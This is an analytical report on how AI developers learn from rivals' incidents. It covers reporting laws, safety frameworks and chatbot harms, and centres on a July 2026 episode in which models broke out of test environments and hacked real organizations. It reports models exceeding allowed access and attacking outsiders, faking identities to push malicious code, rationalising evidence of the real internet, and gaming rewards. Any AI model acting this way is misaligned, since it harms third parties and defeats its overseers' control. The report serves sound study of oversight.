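OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom gave that order in September. In Congress, the proposed Frontier Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents and would block state laws on such reporting. Transformer reports a concern that the state laws would lapse before the federal system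 was ready.

### The European duty

Under the EU's AI Act, developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must report any incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU began enforcing these rules in August 2026.

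Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It allows two days for a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reports should include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses.

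This is much closer than California's short statement to what a competitor would need, but the AI Office must keep confidential information secret. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows European authorities to share such information with governments outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. A government could then warn developers about a common flaw without passing on the original report. The code also lists past incidents and incident databases among the sources developers can use to assess their own risks, so a published failure can enter a rival's formal risk assessment.

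### A lawsuit and a secret framework

A court case over a different California law could weaken the rules on disclosure. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would win later, according to LawAI. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

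Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling in the case could also undermine SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois, although the case does not directly concern SB 53. Opponents of the suit think this is unlikely. If it happened, competitors would mainly lose the safety documents that developers must publish, because competitors never see the incident reports.

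The federal government also tests models before release, under rules it has not published. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary testing framework, which the White House completed that summer and showed to only a few companies. Transformer reports that the framework encourages developers to submit models only when they are almost ready for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding information about it in early November. So if a competitor's model comes out late, other developers cannot tell whether government testers found a danger, the government asked for more time, or the product wasn't ready.

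### Confidential exchange between companies

Developers can also warn each other privately. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced that its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Private warnings can include technical details that would be dangerous to publish, and they can arrive before the developer has prepared a public account. In Ding's model, keeping a warning from rivals can prevent it from speeding them up, but warnings shared through the forum go to rivals.

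Outsiders cannot measure how well the exchange works, because successful warnings may leave no public trace. In July, however, Anthropic gave OpenAI's public announcement as the reason for searching its own records. If a private warning had reached Anthropic earlier, it had not led to the same search.

Contractors can also carry information between developers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's systems after the testing firm Irregular reportedly misconfigured the model's test environment. Irregular had also worked with Anthropic, and a spokesperson described the fault as the same one Anthropic had already disclosed, according to Transformer. A contractor that learns of such a mistake from one client can check its work for its other clients, without any of them sharing secrets with a competitor.

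Competition law may make companies more cautious about talking to each other. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit is about an alleged slowdown, not the exchange of safety information. Still, a company's lawyers would probably be more comfortable with a message describing a flaw in a test environment than with one that also gave the next model's release date.

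### Why incident counts mislead

Public databases collect reports from many of these sources, mostly the news. They are useful for finding examples of a particular failure, but a poor measure of how often failures happen or which developer is safest.

Incident counts depend on what is treated as a single incident. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit catalog, groups articles about the same event under one number. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to find and classify news stories. One of its entries, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*, classifies an article about OpenAI's response to the hack as an "AI Incident". If the monitor also has an entry for the hack itself, anyone adding up the entries will count one failure twice and treat a safety measure as evidence of more danger. Counts can also be too low if they combine separate failures. The fault in the test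 environments affected both Anthropic and Meta, so it could reasonably count as one failure or several.

Developers also differ in how hard they look for incidents and how many they publish. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, notices eight and publishes all eight, while another has 20, notices eight and publishes four. The second appears twice as safe, although it had twice as many incidents. A rise in known incidents over time can be equally misleading. The incidents that Anthropic found in July had happened earlier, and if every developer searched, the number of known incidents would jump even if their systems were becoming safer.

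Incident counts are more informative when developers also report how many tests they reviewed. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an Anthropic representative gave California legislators figures that amount to about two incidents per 100,000 test logs. If another developer reported three incidents without saying how many tests it had reviewed, its rate could be much higher or lower.

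Failures that nobody notices are the hardest to count, especially if a model can alter the records of what it did. A developer could estimate their number by having two teams search the same logs separately. If one team found 20 incidents, the other found 15, and 12 were on both lists, the second team caught 60% of the first team's incidents. If it also caught 60% of all incidents, there would be 25 in total, including two that neither team found. This works only if the teams tend to miss different incidents. If both used the same AI model to read the logs, they would probably overlook the same ones, and the estimate would be too low.

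### What a useful report contains

Arnold and Llerena list questions that the first public accounts of the July hack left open, such as how secure the test environment was, what incentives the models had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. The answers would be useful to other developers, and most could be published without giving attackers much help.

| Detail | How a competitor could use it | What to withhold |
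|---|---|---|
| How the model got out | search its own test environments for similar openings | working attack code and unrepaired vulnerabilities |
| The model's task and incentives | judge whether its own training or tests create the same pressure | the most dangerous test material |
| Which safeguards were switched off | judge whether its released models face the same risk | ways around safeguards still in use |
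| How and when the developer noticed | check whether its own monitoring would have worked | exact detection rules |
| What the developer changed, and how it tested the change | copy or improve the fix | weaknesses that remain |

How much to withhold about an incident depends on its cause. Attackers learn almost nothing from the news that someone left an internet connection open during a test. Describing an unknown software vulnerability, like the one OpenAI's models used, is more dangerous. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish the details once a fix is available.

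Some of the most useful details, such as warnings that managers ignored or checks that staff skipped to meet a deadline, would embarrass the developer without helping attackers. Redactions are therefore easier to justify when they protect security than when they protect a reputation. Evaluators could help readers tell the two apart by stating the reason for each redaction.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could require a company to give a simple notice while it is still dealing with an incident and a fuller account afterwards. A short notice can be enough to start a search, as it was for Anthropic. A competitor would usually need the fuller account to fix a similar flaw or to decide whether it justifies delaying a release.

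## Company policies and conduct before July 2026

Many AI developers have published *safety frameworks*, policies on which dangers trigger which safeguards or pauses. If a developer committed in its framework to respond to rivals' failures in a particular way, outsiders could compare that commitment with what the developer later did.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that thirteen organizations had published frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of them said or implied that they would judge their own models' risk partly by comparison with competitors' models.

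### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section about competitors with weaker safeguards to its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, for example in helping people make biological weapons. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model at either level without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share evidence that they are.

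OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. This is plausible for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist group can already get help from one developer's model, a second model that offers the same help adds little danger.

Other risks grow with the number of users. Suppose two chatbots have 10 million users each, and one user in a million is seriously harmed with weak safeguards, compared with one in 10 million with strong ones. Then 11 people are harmed if only the competitor's safeguards are weak, and 20 if both chatbots' safeguards are. Williams and colleagues include bad health advice and help with suicide among these risks.

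OpenAI would also have to judge another company's model correctly. In May 2025, Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed one of the company's thresholds, and a competitor would have had even less evidence. Small concessions could also compound. If five developers in turn each raised the accepted level of risk by 10%, it would end up 61% higher.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the week OpenAI published it. Part of the argument for such a clause is competitive. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, warns that safety standards fixed at one date could put a developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. OpenAI has since written a separate policy for legal compliance, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that the company will keep using the older policy.

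### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if safety work fell behind. The promise always had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

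Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and no longer implies that Anthropic will pause alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

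Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. It had hoped that crossing a danger threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models did well enough on quick safety tests of biology knowledge that it could no longer show that the risk was low, and it could not show that the risk was high either. It added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to put some of the strictest security measures in place.

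Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts from a lower level and will adopt stricter safeguards if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic did not weaken the protections it already had.

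The policy includes three commitments about competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could do or greatly speed up the work of large, leading research teams. Anthropic does not discuss how a competitor's incident could affect each commitment, so the last column of the table describes possible effects.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Possible effect of a competitor's incident |
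|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | a long setback for the competitor could give Anthropic the lead, so the commitment would apply |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | match or exceed their safety, with delays if necessary | the incident could show that one competitor cannot make that argument, so the commitment would no longer apply |
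| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | the competitor's account of its repairs could reveal such a safeguard |

A competitor's serious failure could therefore release Anthropic from a promise to be careful, even though that failure might be evidence that Anthropic's own models were dangerous. OpenAI's clause has a similar weakness, because an incident could help confirm that a competitor's safeguards were inadequate.

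The commitment to match careful competitors resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm holds back as long as the other does. It depends on seeing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic expects to often lack that information. The commitment to delay when ahead is more demanding. In the same model, a large lead makes restraint less attractive, so Anthropic may be least willing to delay when the commitment applies.

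Critics objected mainly to the loss of the pause. Williams and Freund argue that deploying an unsafe model would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation under the old promise, and that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. They doubt that a published report of high risk would have the same effect if Anthropic deployed the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the changes and described developers' frameworks generally as having "weak teeth".

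Williams and Freund still supported the new policy on balance. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought the old exception would have tempted the company to argue that any extra risk was small. They also welcomed Anthropic's promise to report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some models that only its staff use. Competitors could learn more from these reports than from a system card, although Anthropic mostly decides what to leave out.

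Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by July. The July 8 version, dated less than two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### What the frameworks say about rivals' incidents

Google's framework has also tied its safeguards to what competitors do. In February 2025, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still notes that some safeguards do much less for society unless all the relevant developers use them. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether similar models are already available with few safeguards. It may also treat its security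 as adequate if that security matches what others use for similar models.

The same assessment takes into account "the historical incidence and severity of related events". A competitor's accident could count as a related event, but Google does not say whose events it means or how they would change a decision.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* comes closest to having a clause about rivals' incidents. Under the framework, Meta assesses the risk that remains after safeguards before it deploys a model. This assessment includes "reported incidents from other relevant models", which could be Meta's own or a competitor's. Executives can then approve the model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. An incident elsewhere could therefore lead Meta to check, fix or delay a model, but the framework does not require any of these responses.

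Meta published this version in April 2026. Meta used to define danger by whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a competitor's equally capable model could make Meta's seem less dangerous. For most purposes, it now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack, and it often compares the model with a world that has no advanced AI, so its standards depend less on competitors. But Meta also dropped an explicit promise to "stop development" of a model with critical risks that it could not reduce. It now promises to continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

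The framework that xAI (2026) adopted on June 30 has no comparable clause about competitors' safeguards. The company says it may use past incidents and incident databases to analyze risks, and may test a model again after a serious incident. It does not specify whether that incident must involve its own model. Much of this wording follows the EU's code of practice, so xAI may have added it to comply with European law rather than because it had learned from a competitor.

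None of these five developers promised to check its systems, fix them, pause work or delay a release because a competitor had an incident. OpenAI did promise to review its safeguards if it found reasonable evidence that they were not working. A competitor's failure could be such evidence if both companies relied on the same safeguard, but OpenAI would have to draw that conclusion itself.

### Companion chatbots and minors

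Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company in October 2024. That week, Character.AI announced new protections for minors and began directing users who mentioned suicide to a helpline. After more families sued in December, the company announced a separate model for teenagers.

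Competitors had reason to check their own chatbots for similar behavior after the first lawsuit against Character.AI in October 2024. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. The company acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If it tested for this problem after the Character.AI lawsuit, it did not announce the results.

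Meta's own case began on August 14, 2025, when Reuters reported that its internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The table compares how long Meta and OpenAI took to respond to the first Character.AI lawsuit and to their own cases.

| Company and response | Time since the first Character.AI lawsuit | Time since the company's own case became public |
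|---|---|---|
| Meta says its chatbots will no longer discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers (August 29, 2025) | 10 months | 15 days |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls (September 29, 2025) | 11 months | 34 days |

Both companies made fixes, and the timing suggests they were responding mainly to their own cases. Meta had also restricted sexual role-play for minors earlier in 2025, but only after The Wall Street Journal tested Meta's own chatbots. Another competitor, xAI, moved in the opposite direction and introduced a flirtatious animated companion in July 2025, nine months after the first lawsuit.

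Regulators then put pressure on the whole industry. On September 11, 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they tested and monitored their companion chatbots for harm to children. In October, California adopted a law on companion chatbots. Later that month, Character.AI announced that it would ban minors from open-ended conversations by November 25, citing questions from regulators among its reasons. In January 2026, Meta, which was about to go on trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms, announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

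Meta's suspension came three months after Character.AI announced its ban, so Meta may have been following a competitor's example. But the approaching trial explains the timing at least as well.

OpenAI also postponed the launch of erotic conversations in ChatGPT during this period. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that they would be available to verified adults from December 2025, but the company moved the launch to 2026 while it improved its method of estimating users' ages. This delay is clearer than most because OpenAI had made the original date public. However, OpenAI was already facing the Raine lawsuit and the federal inquiry, so the delay does not show that it had learned from a competitor.

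Lawsuits and regulators therefore explain these responses better than learning about the hazard does. But companies can also learn from each other's lawsuits. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case against Character.AI to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling gave other developers reason to think they could be liable for similar harm, and so to be more careful even if their estimate of the danger had not changed.

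### Sexualized images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of women, and some of children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

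On January 9, 2026, xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Five days later, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. California's attorney general opened another on the day of X's announcement. Public and official pressure is the most likely explanation for these fixes.

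Google and OpenAI had reason to check their own image tools. WIRED had reported in December that people were using both companies' chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, although the companies' rules prohibited sexualized images of people without their consent. Neither company announced a review or pause of its image tools in response to the Grok scandal. They may have changed their filters without announcing it, which outsiders would find hard to detect. Google released a new image model in February, and OpenAI released one in April. Outsiders cannot tell whether the scandal delayed or accelerated those releases without knowing the companies' earlier schedules.

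Competitors may have thought they had little to learn from the scandal, because the danger of fake sexual images was already well known and some of the causes were specific to xAI. The company had offered a "spicy" setting for sexual content since August 2025, and Grok's replies appeared on a social network where other users could see and copy the requests. Competitors could learn more from the scandal about how governments would react than about what image models could do.

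Governments also made demands of companies that had not caused the scandal. In January, a group of US senators asked Meta, Alphabet, Snap, Reddit and TikTok, as well as X, to describe their protections against sexualized deepfakes. The British government moved to ban tools designed to create fake nude images. If competitors later strengthened their safeguards, they may have been responding to these demands rather than learning from xAI's failure.

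The episode also gave competitors an excuse to lower their standards, since one developer had released an image tool with weaker safeguards and it was heavily used. Google and OpenAI did not publicly relax their rules on such images in response. The clauses about competitors in their frameworks would not have applied, because those clauses concern catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks.

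### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company was warning about a dangerous capability rather than harm that had already occurred. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their software.

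Anthropic was more cautious in this case than it had promised to be. It stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, and the February rewrite had removed the policy's references to cyberattacks.

The partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop competing AI models. They could use Mythos Preview to check and fix their software, and they also learned more about Anthropic's progress than the public did. OpenAI was not among the partners named at the launch.

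On April 14, a week after the warning, OpenAI expanded its own restricted program, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of verified security workers and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its latest model that refused fewer requests for legitimate security work. At the end of April, days after criticizing Anthropic's approach, Altman announced that a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would go first to a limited group of defenders.

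OpenAI may have expanded the program so that defenders could repair their software before more capable models arrived, which would be a cautious response to the danger. It may also have wanted to keep security customers from turning to Anthropic. Or the timing may have been a coincidence, since OpenAI had started the program in February and was already preparing for more capable models. A week is also little time to adapt a model and arrange access for thousands of people, but the press had revealed the existence of Mythos in late March, so OpenAI had nearly three weeks' notice.

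The expansion is not good evidence that OpenAI sped up, because wider access for defenders does not count as acceleration by Ding's standard. OpenAI's main release dates do not show a clear acceleration either. It released GPT-5.5 on April 23, seven weeks after GPT-5.4, which had followed GPT-5.3-Codex by only four weeks. The warning could still have led OpenAI to bring forward a release planned for May, or to delay one planned for early April.

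OpenAI did not announce that the warning had led it to pause any work or search its own models for the same abilities. It needed a special search less than the chatbot companies did, because its framework already required tests of hacking ability. In February, it had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk for cybersecurity.

Legal pressure explains less here than in the other two episodes. No lawsuit or regulator had forced OpenAI to expand the program, although governments were paying attention. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. Competition and concern about the danger both remain plausible explanations.

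## What developers did after the July 2026 disclosures

In July 2026, several developers learned that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic later published accounts of what they did next, with dates that help readers tell whether each company was responding to a rival's failure or to its own.

| Date | Event | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and stops some uses of its models in research | its own investigation |
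| July 23 | Anthropic begins searching the records of its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI's disclosure |
| July 23 | Anthropic stops those tests | suspicious records that the search turned up |
| July 28 | Employees of leading developers publish a petition on pacing | a mixture of older worries and the July incident |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three break-ins | its search |
| August 4 | The UK's AI Security Institute reports that models attacked real targets during its tests | an alert from its own security team |
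| August 7 | OpenAI pauses some work on a new model, Astra | test results for Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI describes a two-week pause in training | the break-in and Astra |
| August 31 | Anthropic describes pauses lasting several weeks | its own incidents, including the one in the UK |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | not stated |
| September 18 | Google confirms three break-ins from May | a press report |

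### What Anthropic did because of OpenAI

Anthropic's staff found all three incidents within a day of starting to look. The incidents involved six test runs and three models, and the earliest, from April, had gone unnoticed by the company for about three months. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. By July 30, Anthropic had contacted two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the break-ins might well have stayed unknown.

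The disclosure also influenced what Anthropic repaired. Its own models had used a connection left open by mistake, and closing it would have fixed that problem. But OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, and Anthropic cites this as a reason for strengthening the isolation itself. It moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to better-isolated systems and had unreleased models look for ways out.

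Anthropic then tested models in simulations based partly on OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident. One model, which Anthropic had deliberately trained on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other simulated systems. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing the details.

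Anthropic's pauses are less directly connected to OpenAI. After stopping its cybersecurity tests on July 23, Anthropic kept outside tests of unreleased models on hold while it wrote new rules for the testers. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen isolation, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Anthropic presents these pauses as responses to its own incidents. OpenAI's disclosure contributed mainly by starting the search.

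Anthropic's freeze on its training environments and its reassignment of about 150 engineers both began in April, so they were not responses to the July disclosures. By early summer, most of the reassigned teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Axios nevertheless lists the reassignment, in the present tense, among the changes that followed the incidents. Anthropic had interrupted training even earlier, in February, when it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards and discarded three days of training.

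Over the following month, Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. On July 30, it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behavior. On August 31, it called them a failure of operational security and also named two faults in the models. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The July account gave competitors a reason to check their internet connections, and the August account added a reason to examine how they trained their models.

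### The British tests

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, AI agents began attacking real targets during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions, such as creating false identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

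Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The gap between the models is less certain than it looks, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In some runs, a badly written task also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules.

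AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems but deliberately given them internet access, so they could reach outside targets without breaking out, and none tried to break out. The news from OpenAI was a reason to expect that a capable model might attack outsiders to finish a test, but even AISI, which specializes in such dangers, did not change this test in the first week after the disclosure. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. It noticed the problem on July 28 only because a general security alert flagged unusual traffic, and it stopped the tests within an hour. AISI acknowledges that it had not reconsidered the risks of open access quickly enough as models improved.

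AISI has since begun auditing its earlier tests for similar behavior, as Anthropic did. OpenAI also acknowledged that two outside testing partners had found its models exceeding the intended limits of tests, in incidents separate from the one at Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's two reasons for pausing

OpenAI had some warning before its models reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. The leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the May observation was. The break-in followed within days, and OpenAI detected the agents' activity only on July 19.

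The near miss thus led to repairs but no lasting pause. The response to the break-in was much stronger. OpenAI immediately stopped using its most advanced models for research tasks in which they could run code or reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored limited access fairly quickly and then reviewed the tasks one by one.

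On August 7, OpenAI reported a separate problem. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and the framework already required safeguards during the development of such a model, so OpenAI would have had to slow some of this work even without the break-in.

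Both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities contributed to the pause that OpenAI described on August 18. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and that run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On August 26, however, it wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities. Altman had also said in late July, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra, that the incident had forced it to pause training. The incident therefore explains at least part of the slowdown, but OpenAI has not published enough to show how much.

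The new safeguards also require extra computing power and can interrupt work, and a competitor that copied them would have to accept both. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Its staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

None of this was a response to a rival. OpenAI's August accounts do not mention Anthropic's July 30 disclosure. OpenAI was already reviewing its own systems by then, so the disclosure gave it little further reason to act.

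### How the pauses looked from outside

On August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Four days later, OpenAI announced its pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* presented the two companies as diverging and suggested they might end up on different release schedules.

Anthropic's August 31 account makes the contrast look much smaller. By then, the company had paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks and restarted most of it. If "several" means at least three, the pause began no later than August 10, so it was probably already under way when Anthropic said that no pause was necessary. Both statements can be true, because the first was about whether its most capable models required a general pause and the second was about particular training environments. But a competitor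 could not have learned of the partial pause from the first statement.

The dates also make it unlikely that Anthropic was following OpenAI's announcement of August 18. OpenAI's earlier remarks about pausing could have influenced Anthropic, although Anthropic does not say they did. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms sustain restraint by watching each other. Here, each company announced most of its restraint only after the restraint had begun, and Anthropic announced its own after most of the work had resumed.

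### Google, Meta and Moonshot

OpenAI's disclosure probably helped to expose incidents at Google and Meta too, through the testing contractor Irregular. On July 27, Anthropic told Irregular about its own three incidents. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The same fault in Irregular's tests had affected Google's Gemini.

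Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in public in the other two. It stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them and about seven weeks after Irregular's notices. Google said it had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. It is unclear whether Google searched its records of other tests or paused any of its own work.

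Meta was quicker to acknowledge its incident, but it also did so after a press report. In early August, it confirmed to Fortune (2026) that its model had hacked another company during one of Irregular's tests. It said it was investigating, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The investigation is evidence of checking, but Meta's own incident prompted it rather than a rival's. Meta did not say it had paused training or postponed a model.

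Other developers learned little about the fault from these later cases because Anthropic had already described it. But the cases showed that models from four companies would attack real systems during a test, which makes it less plausible that any developer's models are immune.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had a milder incident. Its Kimi K3 model reached the internet during an outside test but did not hack anything, because the answers it needed were freely available, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026). Moonshot's response is unclear, but it had already published the model's weights and so could not have withdrawn the model by then.

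It is also unclear what SpaceX's AI unit and DeepSeek did after July 21. Their silence would be weak evidence that they did nothing, because a developer that searched its records might have found nothing worth announcing, or something it preferred not to disclose. The public did not learn of Anthropic's own search for a week, or of its pause in training for about a month.

### Releases before and after July 21

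If the disclosures made developers more cautious about deployment, they might have waited longer between releases. The table lists some of the main releases from March to early December 2026. It leaves out many smaller models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| Developer | Release | Date | Weeks since its previous release in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 5 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 7 |
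| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | by July 21 | at most 13 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | at least 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November | 8 to 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (selected partners only) | April 7 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | 9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | 22 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | July | |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 16 | |
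| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon (selected users only) | October 28 | |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | November 18 | 3 |

The dates for Mythos Preview and Muse Spark 1.1 come from Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). The autumn dates come mainly from the developers' announcements and from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

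OpenAI's releases show no clear change. The table lists three OpenAI releases in the 20 weeks up to July 21 and two in the 20 weeks after. But the first period begins on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.4, and starting it a day later would leave two releases in each period. A two-week pause in training would also be hard to detect, because the intervals between OpenAI's releases had already varied by three weeks in the spring.

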